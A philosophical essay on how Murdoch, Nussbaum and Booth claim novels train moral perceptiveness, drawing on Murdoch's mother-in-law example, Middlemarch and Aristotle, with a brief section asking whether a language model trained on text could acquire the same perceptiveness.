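# Novels and moral attention: what Murdoch, Nussbaum and Booth say readers gain, and whether a language model could gain it from text

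## The argument in outline

Several twentieth-century philosophers and critics held that good novels train their readers to notice what matters morally in particular people and situations. Iris Murdoch (1919–1999) was an Irish-British philosopher who taught at Oxford and published twenty-six novels. Martha Nussbaum is an American philosopher whose work on Aristotle led her to fiction. Wayne Booth was an American literary critic whose best-known book on this subject is *The Company We Keep* (1988), about stories and character. Danilovich (2024), in *The Ethical (Re)Turn*, counts Nussbaum and Booth among the first contributors to a revival of moral questions in literary study in the 1980s and 1990s. The claim now bears on language models too, since they learn from enormous quantities of text, including fiction, and might gain from it whatever human readers do.

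An ordinary case shows the ability these writers cared about. At an office lunch, a manager tells how a new colleague, in his first presentation, mixed up two clients' names in front of them. Everyone laughs, including the new colleague. Anna and Peter both believe it is wrong to humiliate people, and both heard the whole story and could see the man's face. Peter goes back to his desk thinking it was a nice lunch. Anna noticed that the man laughed a moment late and then stopped talking, and she goes to find him. If asked whether the man had gone quiet, Peter would say yes, but it hadn't struck him as mattering.

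*Perceptiveness* is a neutral name for what Anna showed and Peter didn't, the ability to notice what matters morally in a particular case. A feature of a situation is *morally salient* to someone when it bears on how to judge the situation or act in it and stands out to her, as the late laugh did to Anna. Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, quote a similar case from the philosopher Lawrence Blum, in which two seated subway passengers both see a standing woman with full shopping bags, but only one notices that she is uncomfortable. They think an account of such cases has to explain why certain features stand out to the perceptive person, how she comes to treat the situation as a moral one before she applies any theory, and why she is more often right about it. Perceptiveness requires accuracy because someone who detects a humiliation at every lunch is jumpy rather than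 perceptive.

Vance and Werner defend only the modest idea that attention tends to go to features that make a moral difference, such as a wince, and that where attention goes affects what people judge and decide. The argument does not require that people see wrongness the way they see red. Writing can steer attention too. In *Salience Perspectives*, Whiteley argues that changing what stands out can have moral consequences even when the information stays the same, as it does in the two newspaper articles she uses as an example.

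### The ethics of choice

Murdoch developed her position in opposition to the moral philosophy of 1950s Oxford. Its most influential figure was R. M. Hare, whose *The Language of Morals* (1952) treated moral statements as prescriptions. On his account, to say that lying is wrong is, roughly, to tell people not to lie, and the prescription counts as moral if the speaker issues it to everyone in a relevantly similar position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Murdoch sets out the assumptions that came with this view, many of them unspoken. On this view, facts can never entail values, and everyone lives in the same world of facts and brings values to it from outside. Ethics is about which acts to perform and on what principles, so a person's inner life matters morally only when it leads to a choice or an action.

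In her essay *The Idea of Perfection*, published in The Yale Review in 1964, Murdoch compared the view of morality she was criticizing to a visit to a shop. The customer walks in entirely free, inspects the goods objectively and chooses. On this view, we use reason to describe the options neutrally, and we give one of them value by an act of will. Her main target was Stuart Hampshire, a philosopher she admired, who had written "I identify myself with my will."

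She granted that the picture had attractions. It did away with mysterious moral properties. It was also democratic, because any normal adult can choose, whereas on a view like hers some people see further than others. And it fits much of life well enough, such as paying a bill when it arrives. But it fits the lunch badly. Peter shares Anna's principle and didn't choose to go against it, because he didn't choose anything. If morality lies in the moment of choice, then nothing of moral interest happened in Peter's case.

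Peter had all the evidence that Anna had, but he did not see that the man felt humiliated. A follower of Hare could answer that Peter simply lacked a fact, and that ethics is not concerned with missing facts. This objection has some force, but a person who regularly misses facts of this kind has a moral failing, however good his principles. Murdoch writes, "I can only choose within the world I can see." On her account, small, continual habits of looking have usually settled most of the matter before we come to choose.

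The quarrel was also about words such as "rude", an example that Murdoch's friend Philippa Foot made famous. On the Oxford view, such a word can be separated into a neutral description and an attitude that the speaker adds. Murdoch thought that moral thinking relies mostly on words of this sort, which she called normative-descriptive. In her best-known example, a mother-in-law moves from thinking her son's wife "juvenile" to thinking her "youthful". Bernard Williams later called such words, which describe and evaluate at once, *thick concepts*. Hilary Putnam, who credited Murdoch, argued that nobody can separate the description from the evaluation.

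The word "cruel" shows why he might be right. Suppose someone who sees nothing bad in cruelty tries to identify cruel jokes by a neutral test, such as whether they cause distress. The test wrongly includes a friend's teasing that stings but does good, and it misses a joke whose victim never hears it. To keep sorting correctly in new cases, this person would have to understand what is bad about cruelty. If that is so, a person with no working grasp of "humiliating" would miss part of what happened at the lunch, even while watching it. Murdoch put this more dramatically in 1956, when she wrote that people who differ morally "see different worlds". Katsafanas, in *Nietzsche and Murdoch on the Moral Significance of Perceptual Experience*, concedes that the image can mislead, because a doughnut can look like a treat to one person and a lump of fried fat to another without there being two worlds.

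The neglect of all this continued after the 1950s. Nussbaum (2003), in *Literature and Ethical Theory*, recalls that when she read a paper on Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl* to the American Philosophical Association in 1980, it seemed a peculiar thing for a young philosopher to do. Lecturers used novels to interest beginners and then set them aside. She acknowledges that Kant and Mill, whose theories were dominant, both wrote at length about virtue and the inner life, though graduate courses mostly skipped those parts.

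### Aristotle on rules and perception

Nussbaum's alternative goes back to a remark in Book 2 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle argues there that virtue is a mean between excess and deficiency, and that the mean is hard to hit. Anyone can get angry, but it is difficult to get angry with the right person, to the right degree, at the right time and for the right reason. Reasoning alone also can't easily determine how far someone may stray from the mean before he deserves blame. Aristotle says these things depend on the particulars, and "the decision rests with perception." Nussbaum quotes the line with "discernment" in place of "decision", and calls it cryptic.

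On the plainest reading, it means that principles don't settle every detail of a particular case. "Be angry in proportion to the offence" is sound advice, but it doesn't determine how bad this remark was, coming from this person, in front of these people. Adding rules doesn't solve the problem, because more detailed rules take finer perception to apply. If the firm in the example banned jokes about new colleagues' mistakes, it would need an exception for jokes that welcome people, and somebody would then have to tell the welcoming jokes from the wounding ones.

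Rabinoff (2018), in *Perception in Aristotle's Ethics*, thinks Aristotle meant something stronger, that perception itself takes in the moral significance of a scene once thought and learning have informed it. She compares this to the way someone who has learned a language sees words on the page without working them out. She rejects a reading on which perception delivers only raw material and the intellect does all the moral sorting. Sorting things under categories is just what rules do, she argues, so on that reading Aristotle would have had no reason to deny that rules could settle the matter. The case for novels needs only the plain reading, which says that rules are useless to people who don't notice when they apply, but Rabinoff's comparison makes it easier to believe that people can learn to notice.

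### The four premises

With that in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Living well needs perceptiveness, and rules cannot replace it.
2. Perceptiveness grows with exercise.
3. Reading certain novels is such exercise, in a way that abstract argument is not.
4. What a reader exercises in reading carries over to life.

Conclusion: reading certain novels helps people to notice what matters morally in their own lives, and so to live well.

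Aristotle and the lunch support the first premise. The second seems plausible only if it means exercise of a good kind, because exercise strengthens bad habits too. Murdoch warned that "a smart set of concepts" can corrupt people very efficiently.

The contrast in the third premise depends on how philosophers usually present their examples. "A man humiliates a colleague; was he wrong?" leaves the reader nothing to notice, because the word "humiliates" already identifies what matters morally. A novelist can put the late laugh in the middle of a page about something else, leaving the reader to notice it. The fourth premise is the most open to doubt. A person might be perceptive about every character in Henry James and still, like Peter, go back to his desk thinking it was a nice lunch. Like the second premise, the fourth is a claim about psychology, and experiments could provide evidence against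 it.

To apply to AI, the argument needs a fifth premise, the *text premise*, that a system trained on text alone can acquire what the reader acquires. This does not follow from the other four. Human readers have laughed at other people and been laughed at before they open the book, and perhaps a novel only has its effect on someone who has had such experiences.

Murdoch asserts the first two premises outright and the third broadly, calling the study of literature "an education in how to picture and understand human situations". She hardly needs the fourth, because she thinks that attending to art is already moral activity. Nussbaum asserts all four, but the last cautiously, saying that readers of James practise an astuteness and a mercy that they "may then at least aim at" in their own lives. According to Carol Donley's 1998 summary of *The Company We Keep*, Booth makes a wider claim than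 the third premise, holding that every encounter with a story brings the reader's character together with the author's and changes the reader, and that much of this change happens during the reading itself.

### Weak and strong versions

The third premise has a weak version, that some novels help, and a strong version, that only novels, or only some novels, can do this. One good case of a novel that helped would establish the weak version. The strong version is false if anything else can do the same, such as a biography, a film or ten years of nursing.

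Nussbaum limits her claims to a few works that she loves and others that may share their relevant properties, rather than to "literature" or even "novels" as such. She holds that those few works help us understand moral perception and emotion in a way we could not manage well without them. In *Against Ethical Criticism*, the American judge Richard Posner, who opposes this whole approach, quotes a stronger-sounding line of hers, that reading novels "develops moral capacities without which citizens will not succeed" in putting any moral or political theory into practice. That sentence makes the capacities indispensable but leaves open whether people could get them elsewhere.

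People can surely become perceptive without novels. Murdoch insists that an unexamined life can be virtuous, and that moral philosophy must do justice to "the virtuous peasant" as well as to Socrates. The peasant presumably didn't read novels. So the strong version is very hard to believe if it means that nobody becomes perceptive without them, and the conclusion doesn't require it. A defender of the weak version still has to specify which novels help. Booth offered no fixed list. According to the University of California Press's description of *The Company We Keep*, he gave up hope of definitive verdicts on good and bad works in favour of a continuing conversation, and called judging books by comparing and discussing them "coduction".

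### What a language model is

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. It starts with adjustable values, often billions of them, set more or less at random. In *pretraining*, engineers run it through a huge collection of text. The model predicts each next piece, and an automatic procedure adjusts the values to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right piece. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. *Fine-tuning* is later training that adjusts the model's behaviour. For instance, people write examples of good answers or rate the model's own answers, and the training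 makes answers like the good examples or the highly rated ones more likely.

Engineers also use the word "attention" for one step in a language model's calculation. As the model processes each piece of text, it computes a weight for that piece and for each piece before it. The weights add up to one, and the model mixes information from the pieces in those proportions. At the word "he" in the story of the lunch, it might put a weight of 0.6 on "colleague" and almost none on "manager". Murdoch took the word from the French philosopher Simone Weil and used it to mean "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality", which snobbery or jealousy can prevent. The two senses share only the name, so a model's having attention in the engineers' sense is not evidence for or against its being perceptive.

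## Murdoch on attention as a just and loving gaze

Murdoch reserved "attention" for the good kind of looking and proposed "looking" as the neutral word, since people also look at each other with envy or contempt. The object of this just and loving gaze, or *moral attention*, is usually another person, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she sometimes extended the idea to animals, trees, languages and situations. Someone can also direct this gaze at an absent friend by thinking about him, as long as she thinks about him rather than about his type or his part in her life. In *The Idea of Perfection*, later the first essay in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Murdoch called this gaze the "proper mark of the active moral agent". She also called attention an effort to counteract illusion, so the word covered both trying to see a person justly and succeeding.

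Murdoch took the word "attention" from Simone Weil (1909–1943), a philosopher and political activist who later became a kind of Christian mystic. Weil thought that the ultimate object of attention was God, and that attending was close to waiting, in that a person empties herself and stays ready for a truth to arrive. Murdoch came across Weil's writings in the early 1950s, and in 1976 she named *Waiting for God* as one of three philosophical works that had influenced her deeply. She dropped the religious side of Weil's account. She also made attention more active, as something a person directs and works at, though the difference isn't sharp. The philosopher Niklas Forsberg thinks Murdoch stayed closer to Weil on this point than most readers suppose, and Murdoch quoted with approval Weil's remark that "will is obedience not resolution".

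### A mother-in-law looks again

Murdoch explained attention through the story of a mother-in-law, M, who comes to think her son's wife, D, youthful rather than juvenile. Murdoch had considered using a religious ritual, in which someone repents by saying certain words, but chose a more ordinary example. At first M finds D good-hearted but unpolished. She thinks D is too familiar with her, brusque, sometimes rude and always juvenile, and she dislikes D's accent and clothes. M feels that her son has married beneath him.

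Over time, M could settle into her grievance and a fixed picture of D as a silly, vulgar girl. But she is intelligent, means well and can criticise herself. She admits that she is old-fashioned, may be prejudiced and snobbish, and is "certainly jealous". She tells herself to look again, and as she observes D, or deliberately thinks about her, M's view gradually changes. D now seems refreshingly simple, spontaneous and cheerful, where before she had seemed vulgar, undignified and noisy.

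These are all thick concepts, and both words in a pair can fit the same behaviour. D may once have laughed loudly at her own joke over dinner. M hasn't discovered any new fact of that sort, but she has changed her mind about what kind of laugh it was.

Murdoch set up the story so that everything in it happens in M's mind, and an onlooker would see no change. M has behaved beautifully to D from the start, so her conduct doesn't improve. The young couple may have emigrated, or D may have died, so M has no new occasion to treat her differently.

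Murdoch wanted the story to show that M has been morally active all this time, doing something worth doing in itself. Stuart Hampshire's view left little room for this, because he held that thinking differs from daydreaming only if it heads towards a conclusion, in action or in judgement. His view rested on an argument about how people learn words for states of mind. A child learns "decide" by watching people who say that they have decided and then act, and some philosophers concluded that the concept consists only of this outward pattern. They could still take "M sees D differently" to mean that if M spoke her mind today, she would say different things than she would have three years ago. Murdoch answered that this could be true even if nothing had gone on in M's mind in between, whereas M had been struggling, for instance against the temptation to enjoy caricatures of D.

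Murdoch also attacked the argument about learning. People go on learning what courage, love and repentance are long after they can use the words correctly, and their image of courage at forty differs from their image at twenty. So the scenes in which a child first learned such a word can't contain everything she will later understand by it. Onlookers who know only the public use of "repentance" may be unable to tell whether she has really repented.

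Christopher Mole points out that Murdoch's story of M and D shows at most that states of mind matter when nothing else is at stake. He thinks a better argument for her conclusion is that the descriptions we use to judge actions already include something about the agent's mind. Handing a guest his coat may be a courtesy or a way of getting rid of him, and no one can judge it without knowing which. If Mole is right, M's inner work also matters in the usual case, where D is alive and M still sees her.

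### Truer, or only kinder

Murdoch stipulated that she would approve of M's change. She conceded that in real life it might be very hard to tell whether M had come to see D justly or had deluded herself. Love of justice might move M, but so might love for her son, or reluctance to think that he had made a mistake. Discovering that she is jealous gives M a reason to distrust her first view of D, but not a reason to adopt the second, which she may hold because she wants her son to have married well.

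In *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego*, Katsafanas (2024) argues that Murdoch gives no reason to think M's later view is more accurate, and that impartial observers might well have sided with the earlier one. Cathy Mason, whom he discusses, replies on Murdoch's behalf that love reveals something that was there all along but that only a loving person can perceive. Katsafanas objects that Murdoch also called love "the source of our greatest errors". A defender could distinguish real love, which reveals, from false love, which distorts, but he thinks this risks making the claim true by stipulation. The distinction also wouldn't help M, who would first need to know which kind of love she had.

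Mark Hopwood suggests asking instead which description of D is a genuine attempt to get past fantasy and engage with her as a real individual. M can partly check this by noticing whether she still enjoys belittling D in her head. But a genuine attempt may fail, so M could pass this check and still be wrong about D.

Murdoch offered a more practical test in another essay in *The Sovereignty of Good*. False conceptions, she wrote, are often "generalized, stereotyped and unconnected", while true ones come with a greater perception of detail. M's first picture would fit any number of young women. If her second picture included things the first left out, for instance that D was brusque with the family's grander friends and patient with a deaf aunt, that would be some evidence that M now sees more, although infatuated people can also picture someone in great detail. M could also ask someone else.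 In *The Idea of Perfection* Murdoch says that a person who knew D, and whose way of thinking M could follow, might help her to see more, which fits poorly with her remark that M could not do this work in conversation. The best check would be D herself, who might at any moment do something that didn't fit M's picture. Murdoch isolated M's inner activity by supposing D dead or abroad, but this also removed the evidence M most needed.

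### The ego and the kestrel

Murdoch took from Freud her explanation of why it is so hard to see other people. She accepted his picture of the mind as "an egocentric system of quasi-mechanical energy", largely formed by its own history and hard for its owner to understand or control. "In the moral life the enemy is the fat relentless ego," she wrote. In *Iris Murdoch on God, Good, and the Limits of Science*, a 2026 paper for the Aristotelian Society, Gomes explains why she thought this obstacle was so serious. She worried that much of what people do comes from forces that take no account of what is good, and that these forces hide the world behind consoling wishes and dreams; determinism itself didn't worry her. A person can't just decide to look properly, because her self-concern affects what she thinks there is to look at.

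This notion is wider than ordinary selfishness. M gains nothing by thinking D vulgar, and she is scrupulously polite, but she has a *fantasy*, Murdoch's word for a picture of others that suits the person who holds it. A fantasy needn't be flattering. According to *The Political Significance of Murdoch's Moral Thought*, a recent short book from Cambridge University Press, Murdoch is most convincing when she connects egocentricity with avoiding painful reality, and egocentricity can take the form of an inferiority complex or paranoia. For example, a man who believes that everyone at a party is laughing at him assumes that he is the centre of their attention.

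Murdoch called the remedy *unselfing*, meaning the quieting of self-concern that lets a person see what is really there. The idea derives from Weil's "decreation". In Murdoch's example, which Brain Pickings (2019) quotes at length, she is looking out of a window, anxious and resentful, brooding on some damage to her prestige and noticing nothing around her. Then she sees a kestrel hovering. Her hurt vanity disappears, and "there is nothing now but kestrel". When she goes back to the other matter, it seems less important. She adds that people can do this deliberately, by giving their attention to nature to clear their minds. Mary Midgley, a friend from her student days at Oxford, explains on Lewisiana that a sharp, direct perception of things that are no part of ourselves is the main thing that pierces the veil.

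The kestrel example makes it believable that self-concern can drop away without an argument or a resolution. But it is an easier case than M's, because M has to attend to the very person she resents, and each look at D may feed the resentment. A strict Freudian could also say that the bird gave the same selfish energy another outlet. Gomes thinks Murdoch was not trying to refute such a sceptic. On this reading, she started from the ordinary experience of something outside us doing us good, much as Kant started from people's ordinary awareness of the moral law, and tried to show that we may trust that experience.

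It is also unclear how much M should think about herself. Murdoch distrusted self-examination, because the self is "such a dazzling object" that someone who looks there may see nothing else. Yet M's change begins with four sentences about herself. Mole gives Murdoch's position better support, but argues that it then seems to imply that trying to become good essentially involves attention to oneself, a conclusion Murdoch wanted to avoid. Her worry was about self-examination that never ends, so she could allow M a short look inwards to find out what is distorting her view, just as someone who sees a smear on everything takes off her glasses and looks at them.

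### Whether the standards of good vision agree

Katsafanas finds four standards in Murdoch's work by which one way of seeing improves on another. The viewer may become more attentive, less selfish or more loving, or her concepts may become richer, as when someone who used to think of courage as daring comes to see it in a man who coolly chooses the labour camp over a compromise with a tyrant. Because M appears to improve in all four respects together, readers may easily assume that the four always go together and always lead to the truth.

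Katsafanas denies this, mainly on the evidence of Murdoch's novels. Harriet Gavender, in *The Sacred and Profane Love Machine* (1974), is full of love, watches her son closely and examines her own feelings with care. Yet she notices nothing during her husband Blaise's nine-year affair. When he confesses, she thinks almost at once about how he must have suffered, and soon about how she can help his mistress. She is tempted to call the affair a "scrape". After Blaise leaves, she offers her devotion to two friends who don't want it, and then looks for the address of a man who turns out not to exist. Bradley Pearson, the narrator of *The Black Prince* (1973), is thoroughly selfish, yet he often sees people acutely, and he is least perceptive about those he loves. Julian, the nineteen-year-old he has fallen in love with, tells him that he doesn't seem to know her at all, and asks if he is sure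 that she is the one he loves.

A defender of Murdoch could reply that Harriet wasn't really attentive, since she missed nine years of her husband's lies. Whether this reply works depends on which of Murdoch's two senses of "attention" is meant. If it means success in seeing someone justly, then attentive people see well by definition, but telling M to be attentive is no more useful than telling her to be right. If it means the attempt, then Harriet attended and failed. Still, people who try to look closely, put themselves aside, think with better concepts and care about others usually see them better than they did before. Katsafanas similarly reads Murdoch as offering ways to break out of a fixed view, without any guarantee and without a single best view for everyone to reach.

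His claim that love and accuracy can conflict is less secure. He imagines a parent who sees a newborn baby as precious, and an observer who sees a slimy, howling infant much like any other. He says the observer is accurate, but the parent's view is better because it is loving. Murdoch, however, rejected the idea that only the detached description is factual. If the baby really is precious, the observer has missed something, and the parent's view is more accurate as well as more loving. This reply doesn't justify Bradley's view of Julian. He knows almost nothing about her but is certain that she loves him, and his love has made him worse at learning about her.

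### Julius King

Murdoch wrote that M was trying to see D justly or lovingly and "not just to see D accurately". Julius King, a character in her novel *A Fairly Honourable Defeat* (1970), illustrates why she added justice and love to accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as very alert to other people's weaknesses, such as their vanity, which he uses to manipulate and harm them. He regards many people with contempt and cannot love anyone. Murdoch half suggests that surviving a concentration camp damaged him morally.

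Julius is perceptive. At the office lunch he would have noticed the new colleague's late laugh before Anna did, and he might have got the manager to tell the story again the following week. So someone can be perceptive without moral attention, and a person who becomes more perceptive may use that ability cruelly. This is consistent with the premise that living well requires perceptiveness.

It is harder to say what Julius lacks. Perhaps he sees everything and only lacks goodwill, in which case love is separate from knowledge. Murdoch usually preferred to say that such a person fails to see that other people are as real as he is. According to the encyclopedia's entry, this means both that the other person is separate and different from anything I project onto him, and that he is like me, a human being with dignity. The philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell adds a third part, what it is like to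 be him. Julius may understand that part very well, since it would help him to know what will hurt.

Julius's contempt hides from him that there is more to a vain man than his vanity. *The Political Significance of Murdoch's Moral Thought* finds this idea in Murdoch's account of compassion. For her, looking at someone compassionately means sensing that "there is more than this", and it doesn't require finding any good qualities in him. On this reading, what Julius sees is accurate, but he stops looking too early. This preserves the link between love and truth, but it probably doesn't explain everything that is wrong with him, because a torturer could stay curious about his victim and keep learning about him for years without becoming a better person.

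### Seeing clearly and doing nothing

Julius is also a problem for Murdoch's view that clear vision largely settles what a person does. She wrote, "If I attend properly I will have no choices," and thought this was the condition to aim for. She likened it to obedience and said that artists would recognise it. For example, when Anna sees that a man is sitting at his desk feeling humiliated, she simply goes to find him.

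Murdoch qualified her claim that what people see compels them to act. She said it does so "often" and "almost automatically", and she allowed that it is sometimes right to act by rule before seeing clearly, and hope the vision comes later. But the claim still seems too strong. Anna might notice the late laugh, understand it perfectly and stay where she is because she is tired or afraid of the manager.

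In *Murdoch on the Sovereignty of Good*, Setiya (2013) ascribes to Murdoch a "radical internalism" about moral reasons, the view that being moved to act is part of fully grasping a situation. He relies on her distinction between two ways of knowing what a word means. Someone can correctly describe a man as "humiliated" and still have only a shallow understanding of humiliation. Someone who understood humiliation in depth, and understood this man, would feel moved to do something.

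Gomes reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Murdoch denied that two people with quite different desires see the same situation when one of them helps and the other doesn't. Many philosophers assume that they can, and so conclude that the desires must explain the difference in what they do. For Murdoch, a person who looks at others in the light of an ideal of goodness sees something the other person can't, for example that someone else's needs are as demanding as her own. Nobody can write that ideal down beforehand as a set of rules, because her understanding of it keeps changing as she looks. On this view, the capacity to take in the world is also a capacity to be moved by it.

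These replies make the claim coherent, but they also protect it from any counterexample, because a follower of Murdoch can always say that someone who failed to act didn't see deeply enough. Yet a woman with severe depression may know from her own experience exactly what humiliation is, recognise it across the room and be unable to get up. More plausibly, seeing clearly usually moves people to act because it takes away the comfortable stories that excuse them from acting, such as "he was laughing too", though fear and exhaustion can still stop them. This weaker claim is enough to support the case for novels, since a person who doesn't see the humiliation can't respond to it.

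### Blindness that others teach

Lawrence Blum has a different complaint, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry. He thinks Murdoch explained people's blindness almost entirely by what goes on inside them and said little about what they pick up from their society. Stereotypes about race, sex, class or age affect whom people notice and how. They mostly affect how people see strangers, whereas jealousy like M's needs a personal relationship. People mostly absorb stereotypes without choosing to, and often without knowing that they have them. Blum traces the gap to Murdoch's stress on effort. She thought that people build up their view of the world mainly through their own acts of attention, although her Freudian psychology should have made her more interested in what simply happens to them. Nussbaum has made much the same criticism. M's own case supports it, since her social class taught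 her to be snobbish about accents and manners.

Bridget Clarke has replied that attention in Murdoch's sense leaves room for criticism of this kind, because a person can turn it on her own assumptions. M does so when she wonders whether she is conventional. *The Political Significance of Murdoch's Moral Thought* goes further and uses Murdoch's psychology to explain why prejudice is so attractive. It treats racism, antisemitism and misogyny as shared ways of avoiding reality. Individuals take up a crude picture supplied by society because it shields them from something they would find hard to face. Attention to individuals works against this, because someone who expects each person to be unique won't think she can tell who anyone is from their group membership.

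That is a good account of the prejudices that comfort people, but it fits less well when someone has merely learned something false. Peter may have missed the late laugh because everyone he has ever worked with treated teasing as a sign of friendship. If so, he isn't protecting himself from anything, and he would need more than humility to see what he had got wrong. Somebody would have to show him how such teasing can feel.

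The same book concedes that Murdoch's account doesn't seem made for people who face prejudice, who often learn to put others first at their own expense. Katsafanas, for example, describes a woman who reads websites that praise submissive wives and comes to believe sincerely that her role is to serve. She grows more attentive to her husband, more loving and less selfish, and she would say that she now understands marriage more deeply. Katsafanas thinks her view of the world has got worse. M needed to think less about herself, but this woman would see her marriage more accurately if she gave her own wishes more weight.

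## Murdoch on why good art resists fantasy

M's view of D changes without the help of a book, and her story doesn't explain why novels should help anyone else to look again. Murdoch explained this in essays she wrote from 1959 onwards, after publishing four novels. She argued that creating a believable character is hard for the same reason that seeing another person justly is hard, and that a good reader shares in the effort.

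### From the Alps to King Lear

*The Sublime and the Good* (1959) disputes Kant's account of beauty. Kant's purest examples of beauty were flowers, birdsong and wallpaper patterns, which please us by their form alone. Murdoch objected that no theory built on such examples could explain the greatness of tragedy. She argued that Shakespeare's tragedies are great art but are not play, so Kant must be wrong that art is essentially play.

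Murdoch got more from Kant's theory of the sublime, the mixed feeling we have in front of a mountain range or the night sky. On his account, our reason requires us to take in the whole of what we see, and we try to do so in imagination but fail. The failure is painful, but we are also elated to have a power of reason whose demands go beyond what the senses can supply. Kant thought this feeling was much like respect for the moral law. Murdoch kept the feeling but made its object other people, who differ from us "to an extent we never cease discovering".

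This led her to define love as "the extremely difficult realisation that something other than oneself is real", and to call it the essence of both art and morals. M never doubted that D existed, so the realisation has to be more than the belief that D exists. M would need to take in, for instance, that a dinner at M's house is also an evening in D's life, and that D may dread it.

Murdoch thought love in this sense had two enemies. One is neurosis, which makes us see other people as figures in a private dream. The other is social convention, as when a man lets his upbringing decide how he reacts to people, so that he sees only a waiter or a duchess and not the individual. This partly answers Lawrence Blum's complaint that Murdoch overlooked the blindness people learn from their society, though she thought convention "the less deadly of the two".

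Neurosis works through fantasy, and fantasy was M's trouble when she first judged D. Murdoch contrasted fantasy with *imagination*, the attempt to picture people as they are. M uses her imagination when she wonders what D makes of her silences. A very inventive novelist may still be fantasising throughout a novel, because imagination in this sense is different from inventiveness.

### Free characters

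A novelist has even more room for fantasy than M. D can do something that doesn't fit M's picture of her, but an invented character does only what the author writes. In passages that Brozzo and Hamilton quote in *Art, Beauty, and Morality*, Murdoch described art as "the continual expelling of oneself from the matter in hand". She had discovered that being interested in other people, in the ordinary sense, didn't teach her nearly enough to create a character who was not herself. She thought great novelists respect their characters' freedom.

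Roughly, a character is free if his actions follow from what he is like, and he isn't there just to carry a message or act out the author's private conflicts. This can't be freedom in the usual sense, since the author decides everything a character does.

Murdoch thought most novels of her century lacked such characters. Literariness' *Analysis of Iris Murdoch's Novels* (2019) describes how she divided them into the "crystalline", which are self-contained, mythic and sometimes allegorical, and the "journalistic", which are factual and half documentary. She preferred the novels of Tolstoy, Jane Austen and George Eliot, who wrote about varied individuals struggling within a society. In her 1961 essay *Against Dryness*, which The Marginalian's *A Fuller Picture of Human Personality* (2019) quotes, she warned that a well-formed work easily becomes a small, self-satisfied myth. Real people and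 contingency, meaning the accidents and loose ends that fit no pattern, break up the myth.

James Wood, reviewing Murdoch's collected essays, *Existentialists and Mystics*, for the London Review of Books, complained that she never examined what the great novelists do with their free characters. A scene from George Eliot's *Middlemarch* shows what Murdoch may have had in mind. Dorothea Brooke, young and ardent, has married Edward Casaubon, a middle-aged clergyman writing a vast scholarly book that he will never finish. Until now the reader has mostly seen him as the neighbours do, as a dried-up pedant. Chapter 29 opens with a sentence about Dorothea, but the narrator breaks it off to ask, "but why always Dorothea?" Eliot then describes the marriage from Casaubon's side. He had expected to be happy and isn't. He suspects that other scholars look down on his work, and he can never get free of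 his "small hungry shivering self".

Casaubon stays cold and suspicious, and he later changes his will to stop Dorothea from marrying a man he is jealous of. But a reader who has been enjoying the neighbours' jokes about him now has to admit that there was more to him. A crystalline novelist might have made him a symbol of barren learning, and a journalistic one might have made him a typical country clergyman, with accurate details of his income and sermons. Neither would have given him his own point of view, from which Dorothea is the one who disappoints.

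Murdoch did not always rank George Eliot so high. In *The Sublime and the Good* she grouped her with Balzac and Dickens, and said that the nineteenth-century novel had given in to convention. She made exceptions for Tolstoy and, among recent novels, Pasternak's *Doctor Zhivago*. *Middlemarch* gives some support for this judgement. *George Eliot* (1997), a British Academy lecture, points out that the novel's first description of Dorothea's uncle, Mr Brooke, moves from the man to a general category meant to explain him, "glutinously indefinite minds". So Brooke is introduced as a type, whereas Casaubon stops being one in chapter 29. Murdoch's standard seems to work better for judging characters, or even single passages, than for judging whole novels.

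Wood also thought that Murdoch's own characters were "as unfree as pampered convicts". Murdoch admitted that she failed to create free characters and called this a sort of spiritual failure, but it doesn't refute her theory. Wood had a better objection to her idea that great artists efface themselves, since Melville and Dostoevsky plainly don't. But an author's personality can be obvious throughout the prose and still leave the characters free. Dostoevsky, a Christian, gave Ivan Karamazov a case against God that many readers find stronger than the novel's answer to it.

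### The reader's share

The argument so far is about authors, and it is weaker when applied to readers. George Eliot had to imagine Casaubon, while the reader is given the result. Murdoch herself called art "a kind of goodness by proxy". When a narrator explains that a man is frightened, the reader hasn't noticed his fear for herself.

Murdoch could answer that reading takes an effort of its own. She described reading *King Lear* as an exercise in overcoming oneself, which is exhilarating and, "if we perform it properly which we hardly ever do, painful". With Casaubon, the reader has to give up a contempt that she was enjoying. Readers also judge the author. Murdoch thought that novelists show how just and truthful they are in the way they portray people, and that weighing their judgements is one of the pleasures of reading. A reader who finds George Eliot too hard on Rosamond Vincy, the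 novel's pretty and selfish young wife, has begun to look at Rosamond for herself, and has to draw on what she knows about people to do so. *Go(o)d in Iris Murdoch*, in First Things, quotes Murdoch as saying that we read great novels "with all our knowledge of life engaged".

A reader can practise recognising what is real on a fictional character like Casaubon. The novel exists independently of its reader, who can't make him kinder by wishing it, and a truthful portrait of him reveals something about real people. But he is an easier case than D. He will never do anything new that might correct a reader's mistake about him, and the reader isn't personally involved with him, as M is with her son's wife.

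Readers may also gain concepts. In *Against Dryness*, Murdoch complained that philosophy had left people with too small a moral vocabulary, and she hoped literature would provide a new one. Someone who can only sort manners into rude and polite will not see D, the daughter-in-law in Murdoch's example, as spontaneous, however long they look.

Yet Murdoch denied that art is a kind of moral instruction. She took it as a fact that art improves us, if art is love, but called this "accidental", because love works at a deeper level than our plans for self-improvement. She meant that improvement is not the purpose of art, not that it is rare. On this view, someone who reads Tolstoy to become a better person is thinking about themselves instead of the characters.

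### Plato's case against art

Murdoch admired Plato above almost all other philosophers, but he wanted to banish the poets from his ideal city. In the *Republic* he observes that the fretful part of us gives poets plenty to imitate, while a calm and sensible character is hard to portray. Murdoch thought this might be a commentary on the failure of many novelists. In *The Fire and the Sun*, her book on Plato and the artists, she traced his distrust to a deeper fear that art "apes the spiritual and subtly disguises and trivializes it". Someone who weeps at a play, for example, may go home feeling purified without having done anything for anyone.

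Murdoch conceded that "almost all art is a form of fantasy-consolation" and that few artists get past it. In the typical bad story she describes, a brave, attractive hero triumphs over every accident and nobody really mocks him. Freud had called this invulnerable hero "His Majesty the Ego", because the daydreamer is really admiring himself. But Murdoch thought Plato had never done justice to art's ability to convey truth.

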